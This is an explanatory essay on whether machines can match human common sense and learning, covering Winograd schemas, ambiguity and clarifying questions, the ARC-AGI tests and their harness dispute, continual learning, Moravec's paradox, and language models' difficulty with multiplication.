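- The sentences must sound natural, ideally so natural that a reader wouldn't notice the ambiguity.

People seem to solve the trophy example by knowing that a thing doesn't fit if it is too big or its container is too small. Levesque and his colleagues therefore expected that a program would need the same common sense to pass the test, and that a program with that much common sense would also be intelligent in other ways.

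In the only public competition, held in 2016, six programs tried 60 related problems, mostly taken from books, and the best got 58% right. In May 2019 a language model fine-tuned by Vid Kocijan's team reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 Winograd sentences. By November another had reached 90.1%, compared with around 95% for people.

Kocijan's co-authors on the 2022 paper included Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque. The group did not think the winners had shown common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the prize would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the challenge without any understanding, and the group now agreed with him. They cited a finding that word associations gave away 37 of the 273 answers, despite the rules. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has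 to get "it" repaired, a word more often used of roofs than trees. Other researchers found that scores dropped significantly after they tightened the scoring and removed such clues, though they examined only models trained specifically on this kind of task.

Kocijan and colleagues also concluded, more broadly, that they had been wrong to assume machines must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to just because people do. Their assumption resembles premise 3 of the original argument, the claim that other methods cannot replace the abilities in which computers are weak. Another method could replace common sense for pronouns in short sentences, but they didn't think this proved much about the rest of common sense, because their sentences covered only a small part of it.

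### Recognising that a sentence is ambiguous

A Winograd sentence has only one right answer. Liu and colleagues built AmbiEnt to test whether models can tell when there is more than one. Each of its 1,645 items asks whether one sentence follows from another, and in about a third of them the answer depends on how the reader interprets an ambiguous phrase. For example, if a couple decides in March to marry "next December", the wedding could be this year or next.

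GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, had to rewrite each ambiguous sentence once for every meaning. Crowdworkers judged its answers correct for 32% of a sample of 50 items, compared with 90% for the rewrites in AmbiEnt itself. Linguists had written and checked the AmbiEnt rewrites, and the crowdworkers only assessed them, so the 90% doesn't measure how well people do the same task. But GPT-4 also did badly on simple true-or-false questions about what a sentence could mean. For 76% of the pairs of meanings, it marked both as possible and also marked each as the only possible one.

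*Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested a later model, GPT-4o, on 62 pairs of AmbiEnt items. GPT-4o detected none of the ambiguities with one form of instruction and 21% with another. These results are not comparable with GPT-4's 32%, because GPT-4 was told that there was an ambiguity and had to explain it. The paper's main experiment used nearly 2,000 sentences that each mention two people and contain a pronoun. In about half of them the pronoun clearly suggests one person, and in the others it could refer to either.

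| | Right person in clear sentences | Ambiguity noticed in ambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People | 77% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, given only the question | 88% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told it may answer "Ambiguous" | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, asked whether context resolves "the ambiguity" | 5% | 100% |
| o3, a reasoning model, told it may answer "Ambiguous" | 42% | 73% |

The models could either answer clear questions or notice unclear ones, depending on the instruction, but could not do both well. However, the comparison favors people. They could answer that the pronoun "probably" meant one person. Shore and colleagues counted this answer as correct if the sentence was clear, and as noticing the ambiguity if it was unclear. If only confident answers count for clear sentences, the human score falls from 77% to 51%.

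Newer models score higher on comparable tests. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested models on words like "here" and "tomorrow", whose meaning depends on who uses them, where and when. GPT-5.2 reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for each type of answer) of 94%, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 89%. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 44% to 86% when the researchers switched on its step-by-step reasoning. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), four models found 83% to 96% of the ambiguities researchers had planted in business tasks. This was easier than noticing them unprompted, because the researchers described the types of ambiguity in the instructions and told the models that there were exactly three.

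### Asking or guessing

In ordinary use, many requests are ambiguous and nobody tells the model so. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, estimated that between 16% and over 50% of the questions in widely used question-answering tests are underspecified, meaning that they leave out information needed to interpret them. Models did better when the researchers rewrote these questions more fully, so some of the models' apparent failures were due to faults in the questions.

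Models often recognise an ambiguity without acting on it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, asked ten older models, including GPT-4.1, whether questions such as "Who played Annie?" were ambiguous. (Several actresses have played her.) Most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but they also called many clear ones ambiguous. When the models had to answer the questions instead, none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers more than clarifying questions.

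More recent models differ widely in how often they ask for clarification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested models on underspecified office tasks and let them ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

A model that asks many clarifying questions may still ask poor ones. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave models ambiguous requests from a simulated user. The user had one meaning in mind and revealed it only if the model asked about it or got it wrong. They called a conversation clean if the model made no wrong assumption and asked no repeated or irrelevant question.

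| Share of clean conversations | General knowledge | Database queries | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31% | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32% | 36% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4, told to ask when a request is ambiguous | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4, with detailed instructions on when to ask | 39% | 45% | 32% |

Without instructions, the models mostly answered without asking what the user meant. Dutta and colleagues used every request once for each of its possible meanings, so a model that always picked the same valid meaning would have clean conversations about 31%, 42% and 33% of the time on the three kinds of request. GPT-5.4 was about half a percentage point above that level on general knowledge, and both models were below it in every other case. Telling GPT-5.4 to ask reduced its wrong assumptions but led to many needless questions. Detailed instructions that the researchers based on its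 earlier mistakes worked better on all three kinds of request.

Guessing does more harm when a model carries out a task than when it answers a question. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computer tasks. The models succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions, 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when part of it was missing. They operated through four different programs. In three of these, they asked for clarification in only 9% to 11% of the underspecified runs, but in the fourth they asked in 27%, so the rate depends partly on the surrounding software. Nobody answered the questions, so a model that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as failing. Huang and colleagues estimated that with answers, the success rate when part of the goal was missing would have risen to about 37%, still less than half the rate with full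 instructions.

This weakness looks more like a result of training than a limit of computation. A model that can identify an ambiguity when asked about it already has part of the ability, and better instructions bring out more. But *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that with instructions alone, models asked about everything or asked vaguely. The paper proposes training that rewards a model for asking at the right time and for asking questions whose answers make the correct response more probable.

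### The charge of statistical imitation

Sceptics can extend Hofstadter's warning from Winograd schemas to language models in general. On this view, a model has learned which words go with "box" and "pen" but not how big a box is. Its success with Bar-Hillel's sentence does not show that it understands language, because textbooks have discussed the sentence for decades and the model has probably trained on the explanation. GPT-4's contradictions support the sceptics, since anyone who understood the word "only" would not apply it to two different meanings of the same sentence.

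The reply is that imitating text this well takes more than copying it. People constantly give models sentences that nobody has written before, and a model can interpret them only if its weights contain something that functions like knowledge of the sizes of things. For a forecast, whether that counts as understanding matters less than whether the method keeps working on unusual sentences. The sceptics have some evidence that it doesn't, such as the drop in Winograd scores once researchers removed the clues, but most of this evidence comes from models that are now several years old.

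Even if the sceptics are right, their argument gives little support to premise 2. They object to learning from text alone, and that objection would apply equally to a non-digital machine that had learned the same way.

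## Learning from few examples and in new situations

Language models needed vastly more text than any person reads before they could tell which kind of pen holds a box. A machine can match people at a skill and still be a poor learner, if it needs far more practice to acquire the skill or can't add to it afterwards. Premise 1 lists learning among the weaknesses of computers, but AI researchers use the word for three different processes:

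- Training adjusts a model's weights on a fixed body of data, usually before anyone uses the model.
- In-context learning happens while the model is in use. If a user explains that a "blick" is a cup without a handle, the model can use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation. Its weights stay the same, so it doesn't know the word in the next conversation.
- Continual learning is the lasting acquisition of new skills or knowledge after a system has been put to use, as when a new employee gets better at the job over several months.

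In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) calls "in-context learning" a misnomer because people normally expect learning to change the learner permanently. But in-context learning is the process to look at when asking whether a machine can cope with a new situation.

### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough data or enough hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In a simplified form, his measure is the average over many tasks of

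(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are whatever the learner brings to the task, such as the expectation that objects don't vanish when something passes in front of them. Experience is the information the learner receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test requires beyond what the practice covered, and it is zero if the test only repeats the practice problems.

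Suppose two people become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after 10 hands and the other after 1,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is the more efficient learner. If the first had already studied a strategy guide, much of their faster progress came from the guide. AlphaZero plays superbly, but by this standard it learned inefficiently, since it trained on about 2.9 billion positions.

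Sample efficiency is a narrower idea that concerns only how much experience, counted in examples or trials, a learner needs to reach a given skill. It matters a great deal when examples are scarce, as with a rare disease, a new job or a machine that breaks in an unfamiliar way, but little for a task like translation, where developers have plenty of text.

By 2015, a digital computer could learn from a single example, at least in one narrow area. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people and programs one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same character among 20 written by someone else. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, the researchers' program 3.3% and a convolutional network 13.5%. The researchers' program built every character out of pen strokes, so by Chollet's measure it owed part of its success to strong priors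 about handwriting.

### A child's words and a model's words

*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) estimates that an English-speaking child receives roughly 100 million words of language by about age 12. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares a similar figure with the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's 2024 model Llama 3. A token is a word or part of a word, and three English words make about four tokens. The paper calls this a difference of three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures give about five. Llama 3's training text comes to about 11 trillion words, which is 110,000 times what the child received and would take more than a million years to hear at the child's rate.

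The comparison understates both what Llama 3 learned and the advantages the child had. Llama 3 learned things from its text that few 12-year-olds know, including programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine. The child could also learn from sights, sounds and other people's reactions, and had a brain shaped by evolution.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, removes part of this unfairness by limiting models to the amount of language a child receives. Its "Strict" track allows fewer than 100 million words and its "Strict-Small" track fewer than 10 million, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). The organisers' text includes transcripts of adults talking to children, subtitles from children's television and simplified Wikipedia articles.

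One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing succeeds half the time. Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported that the winning models in the first competition outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many teams trained their models on easy text first and harder text later, because children seem to learn that way, but this mostly failed to help.

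More recent winners have focused on learning more from each sentence. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the winner of the 2025 Strict-Small track on language tasks learned by filling in hidden words, and changed which words it hid as training went on. Other strong systems combined filling in hidden words with predicting the next word. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 competition adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

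These results suggest that a neural network doesn't need trillions of words to learn grammar. The additional text probably matters more for learning facts and doing a wider range of tasks, which BabyLM mostly doesn't test. The competition also lets models read the text ten times and sets no limit on computation, so part of the improvement comes from using more computation to make up for having less data.

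### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published his definition with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public task, the first grid of each pair shows green lines on a black background. In the second grid, every area that a green line completely encloses is yellow, while areas with a gap in the line stay black. Most people understand the rule after two or three examples, without being told that enclosure matters.

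Every task has a different rule, so memorising answers does not help. The tasks need no language or school knowledge, only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as a sense of objects, basic geometry and the difference between inside and outside. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop to run the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve one of these tasks. They take about five minutes on average for ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025 whose tasks combine several rules. More than 400 untrained people tried the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and the foundation kept only tasks that people could solve.

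| Test | Who | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Winner of the 2020 competition | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Best competition result, 2024 | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, March 2025 | 0% to 1.3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Winner of the 2025 competition | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Winner of the 2026 competition | 91.25% |

The 2020 winner used brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations, such as "rotate" and "fill", until one fitted all the examples. In 2024 teams made progress with test-time training, which briefly trains a network on the few examples in a task before it answers. That year OpenAI's o1 and o3 also showed that language models could solve many of the puzzles if they reasoned at length first. Models that answered without such reasoning still did badly in March 2026, however much text they had trained on.

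eWeek reported the scores for general models in March 2025, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported the December results for that year's competition. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI without internet access, according to her team's press release. Another entry, a network with only 76 million weights trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, far above the much larger general models of March 2025.

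High scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 no longer prove that a model can learn from few examples, because it may have practised on thousands of similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the successful ones, as often as the budget allows. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as plain numbers. In its reasoning, the model used ARC's colour code, referring to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the instructions didn't mention ARC or colours.

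### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to find out by experiment which coloured squares are the guards and what happens near them. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned so far.

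The foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. When it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve all of them.

The score measures how few moves a player needs. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of moves among the people who finished it, divides this by the number the AI used, and squares the result. If people need 10 moves, an AI that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. An AI that uses fewer moves than the median can earn a small bonus. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a player who finishes the first three as efficiently as people do and then gets stuck receives 6/15, or 40%.

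At the release the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% after the foundation's rescoring in April. An AI would get the same score by finishing the easy first level at human efficiency in about one game out of 13, and nothing else. The scores then rose within months:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
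| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (reported in December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (reported in December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (reported in December) | 81.2% | – |

### The dispute over the harness

A harness is the software that sends each picture of the game to the model and returns the model's move. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model can carry notes from one move to the next, but not its private reasoning.

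In July 2026 OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move, because it could see its earlier moves and short notes but not the plans behind them. In long games the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old messages when the history grew too long. On the 25 public games its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The human baseline leaves out people who gave up on a level, so it is harder to match than the average person's performance.

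ARC Prize kept the harness simple because a common interface makes companies' models comparable, and because people can make a model look clever by building their own understanding of the games into the software around it. In one variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed on other public games. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without that harness. Some later harnesses did better on the public set. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. The team reported 99%, but ARC Prize had not verified the result and considers the public games easier than the private ones.

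OpenAI's two settings are less open to this objection, because the company also uses them in its ordinary products and they contain no advice about games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* now reports results with both the Standard harness and the provider's settings. With the provider's settings, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than its best result with the Standard harness, which it reached at maximum reasoning effort. Keeping its earlier work helped Astra far more than thinking longer about each move.

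News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different conditions. The right comparison for progress between models uses the Standard harness for both, where the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The 99.9% is more informative about whether a computer can learn a new game from few trials, because the human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

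With its own context management and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and acknowledged that this had not happened. The old claim that computers need far more trials than people to learn something new is now false, at least in small games with fixed rules.

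But the number of moves is only one measure of how efficiently a system learns. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers were paid roughly $13 to $18 a game. The energy a tester's brain used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The score also leaves out what Astra learned before the first move, which counts as priors or experience under Chollet's definition. This may include practice on similar games, although the foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence because, unlike most of life, the games always respond in the same way to the same move and have a definite end.

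The foundation is already developing ARC-AGI-4, which is due in early 2027 and which Faisal describes as a test of inventing new ideas. The foundation chooses each new test to be hard for the machines of the time, so initial scores are likely to be low.

### Learning that lasts

Astra's weights are the same after a game as before it. They are easy to change, but training a network on something new often destroys what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Even a network that only adds two weighted inputs can show why this happens.

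1. The first task is to answer 1 when both inputs are 1. If both weights start at 0, training raises them equally until each is 0.5, and the answer is right.
2. The second task is to answer 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Only the first weight affects this answer, so training lowers it from 0.5 to 0.
3. Back on the first task, the network now answers 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is wrong.

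Weights of 0 and 1 would solve both tasks, and training reaches them if the two tasks keep alternating. The network therefore had enough capacity, and the forgetting came from the order of training. Erden describes the same pattern in large networks, which lose earlier tasks when trained on one task after another but retain them when trained on all the tasks together.

Repeating old examples during new training, called replay, therefore works. Erden objects that replay becomes impractical over a lifetime. If a system learns one lesson a day and repeats every earlier lesson each time, it has gone through 500,500 lessons after 1,000 days, counting repeats. Repeating only a sample takes less computation, but he thinks the older knowledge then fades.

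Besides forgetting old tasks, a network can gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues gave a network thousands of image tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a single-layer network. The researchers largely prevented this decline by continually resetting a small number of units that the network was hardly using.

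Work on language models has since reduced forgetting without solving the general problem. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) used a model with a large table of small memory slots, only a few of which affect any one answer. When they taught it new facts, they changed only the slots that the model used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they trained all the weights on the same facts. Also in 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then learn from them. It later answered 47.0% of questions about the passages correctly without seeing the passages again, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passages alone. But as it studied more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones.

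The large gains on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 came instead from better memory outside the weights. One example is the provider settings that helped Astra. Another is an approach by Alexis Fox and colleagues, which won the foundation's first prize for a research paper and has a model search a complete record of what it has seen and done. Notes can last beyond one game or conversation if the model reads them in a later session, and they may be enough for facts, such as a customer's preferences. They are less promising for skills that are hard to put into words. A model also has to find and read the right notes each time, whereas a person who has learned to drive can do so without consulting instructions.

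### What the critics think is missing

The best-known critics of present methods disagree about what is missing, but none thinks that digital computers are incapable of learning as people do. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in 2019 that statistical pattern recognition isn't enough for robust generalisation, as summarised in Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026). People can combine familiar parts in new ways, for example by applying a rule they know to an object they have never seen, while a neural network tends to fail when a problem is unlike its training examples. Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

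Astra's record in unfamiliar games is evidence against Marcus's pessimism, although it supports his recommendation. In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured parts. When it could also run code, it wrote separate programs to find a way through the maze in tu93, fight the guards and predict the patrols. Explicit symbols evidently help, but Marcus expected that designers would have to build them in, and Astra, a neural network, produced them itself while playing.

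Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, thinks text is the wrong material to start from. He often remarks that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. In talks he has also compared the amounts of data in bytes instead of words. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second, the child has received

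16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each receives about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. By this count the child has received slightly more data, almost all of it visual. LeCun concludes that machines should learn how the world works mainly from video, by predicting in outline what will happen next rather than predicting every pixel.

LeCun's calculation undermines the claim that children learn from 100,000 times less data, but it doesn't show that sight is essential, since children born blind learn to speak and reason. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle the question either, because its grids of coloured cells require little knowledge of how physical objects behave. A robot that learned to work in an unfamiliar kitchen as quickly as a person, after training mostly on text, would be much stronger evidence against LeCun's view.

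Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit more computation have always beaten methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Supporters of ever larger language models often quote the essay, but in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that such models are a dead end. He said they learn to predict what people would write, whereas animals learn throughout their lives by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting.

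Developers have answered part of this objection by also training models on problems with checkable answers, such as programming, where a model tries something and learns from the result. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, this works only if the model already knows enough about the field and the field provides exact feedback, while human reasoning isn't limited in this way. The other part of Sutton's objection, that models stop learning once they are in use, still applies to Astra. ARC-AGI-3 can't detect this weakness because it scores every game separately, so a model could get 100% even if it were no better prepared for its hundredth game than for its first.

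## Whether machine strengths and weaknesses form a lasting pattern

Computers overcame some of the weaknesses in premise 1 much sooner than others. If the order follows a rule, forecasters could use the rule to predict which weaknesses will last longest. The best-known proposed rule is Moravec's paradox, the claim that abstract reasoning is easy for machines but seeing and moving are hard.

### Moravec's paradox

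Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, stated the paradox in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. In a later essay, *The Universal Robot*, he traced the discovery to the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs for pure reasoning already performed about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and lift a few blocks, and often failed.

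Moravec's explanation was evolutionary:

1. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to refine these skills. Abstract thought is probably less than 100,000 years old.
2. The more natural selection has refined a skill, the harder it is for engineers to reproduce.
3. The oldest skills are mostly unconscious and feel effortless, so people mistake them for simple ones.

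Reasoning feels hard, on this account, because people are still bad at it.

Moravec expected the gap to close, although his word "impossible" makes him sound like a supporter of premise 2. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalled predicting in *Mind Children* that $10,000 personal computers would reach humanlike performance in forty years, or by about 2028. He based such dates on estimates of the brain's computing power. He thought machines would acquire all human skills, and that the paradox described the order in which they would do so.

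### Erdil's version and its forecasts

The age of a skill alone can't explain how hard it is for computers to replicate. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Ege Erdil's *Moravec’s paradox and its implications* (2024), which gives this example, argues that a skill is hard to replicate if it is old and if getting better at it also helped animals to survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communicating well brought an animal little advantage while the rest of its species communicated badly, and general reasoning is too recent for natural selection to have refined it much.

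The human genome is too small for evolution to have written these skills directly into it. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take up 100 terabytes at one byte each, while the genome holds less than a gigabyte. Erdil concluded that evolution shaped the brain's structure and its way of learning, and that each person learns the rest during their lifetime. If he is right, machines need a better learning method to improve at the old skills, and researchers could in principle find one.

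Erdil also proposed recognising such skills by the gap between the median person and the best after equal training. He suggested that a large gap is a sign that machines will take over the task early. Natural selection tends to leave people roughly equal at whatever it has refined for long enough. Nearly everyone walks and recognises faces well, but the best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as typical ones. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so they think chess is harder than walking.

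A reader of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that physical skill also varies enormously, since hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast however much they trained. Another reader replied that gymnastics is not an old skill, but walking and running are. The fastest marathon took about two hours, and a typical 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, which is 4.5 times as long. If the same person played a chess champion with 4.5 times as much thinking time, they would still lose. The reply is reasonable, but it compares a ratio of times with the result of a game, and there is no common scale for judging which skill varies more.

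Erdil listed, without ranking, four kinds of work that he expected machines to automate early: the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill (such as novels and music), and large parts of senior management. In management, he expected AI to make people more productive rather than replace them. He expected machines to take longer to automate the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, because it demands dexterity.

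Mathematics and software have gone roughly as he expected. Models now solve research-level problems in mathematics, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and the figure doesn't count engineers' work in deciding what to build. Robots still fail at many household chores. His expectations for art and management are harder to check because neither has an agreed measure of success.

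This is a good record but weak evidence for the evolutionary theory. Reasoning models were already improving quickly at mathematics and programming when Erdil wrote in December 2024. Ranking jobs by how much digital training data existed would also have produced nearly the same list without any reference to evolution, and Erdil counted abundant data as a reason to expect early automation. Vision is a better test because his theory implies that it should be among the last skills machines learn, yet networks learned to name objects in photographs years before chatbots wrote fluent English. The theory fits better with the precise spatial tasks that were still hard for multimodal models in early 2026.

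### Whether the paradox is true at all

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, which the website AI as Normal Technology published in January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks and two ratings for each, one for people and one for machines. The tasks would fall into four groups:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
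|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

According to Narayanan, AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are hard for people but easy for machines, or the reverse. Tasks that are easy for both are boring, and there is almost no progress to report on tasks that are hard for both. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of these four groups. Knowing that a task is hard for people then gives no clue to whether it is hard for machines. But if researchers ignore the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, that choice alone creates a pattern in which every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse.

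This is a strong objection to the popular version of the paradox, in which machines are generally good at whatever people find hard. It is a weaker objection to what Moravec wrote in 1988, which compared checkers and intelligence tests with perception and mobility and made no claim about all tasks. Robots were worse than small children at picking up blocks, regardless of which other tasks were easy or hard. The tasks in the bottom right group also matter little to whether AI can reach human level, since people can't do them either.

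Narayanan also rejected the claim that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had praised STRIPS, a planning program from around 1970 that worked out how to rearrange blocks. Narayanan replied that such programs work only in closed domains, where exact rules determine everything that can happen, and fail in the real world because reasoning there draws on common sense. He suspects there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning. In law, for instance, no one can generate millions of arguments and find out immediately which are good, as a chess program can with moves. He concluded that AI could not yet replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research.

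The results of 2026 support the distinction between closed and open domains, although the boundary is moving. Models have advanced most in mathematics and programming, which are fairly close to chess in that a proof is either valid or not and a programmer can run tests on code. Research is more open. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample. But Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

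Narayanan's claim that open-ended reasoning remains unsolved therefore still holds, but it describes only the present. His explanation, that models lack quick and accurate feedback in these fields, doesn't imply that they will always lack it. He made the same point about robots, calling it "false comfort" to assume that physical skills will stay hard, because people said the same about computer vision until a breakthrough around 2012.

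### Language models that could not multiply

The strengths and weaknesses of large language models have not always fit Moravec's paradox or the Fitts list. By 2023 the models could write fluent letters and explain jokes, but they often got multiplication wrong, even though calculation had been the least disputed strength of computers since the 1940s.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough study of this weakness. ChatGPT correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers got longer. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes it was trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The same thing happened when they trained it to write out every step of long multiplication,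 and when they kept training it long after it had stopped improving, which cost $50,000 for one version.

The models often got part of an answer right. In 487 × 956 = 465,572, the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, because 7 × 6 = 42. The first digit follows from their rough size. Models picked up shortcuts like these and failed on the digits in between, which depend on the rest of the calculation. They also seemed to have memorized some answers. On one kind of problem, 82.3% of the correct answers came after working that contained at least one mistake.

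Predicting the next word makes carrying hard because a model writes a number from left to right, while carries move from right to left. For example, 333 × 3 is 999, but 334 × 3 is 1,002, so changing the last digit of the input can change the first digit of the answer and the number of digits. A person multiplying on paper starts at the right and writes the first digit last. A model that answers immediately has to choose the first digit before it has written anything, so it must do all the carrying in a single pass through its layers. Longer numbers need more carrying, but the number of layers stays the same. Memorized answers help less as numbers get longer, because there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers but 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and hardly any of the larger products appear in ordinary text.

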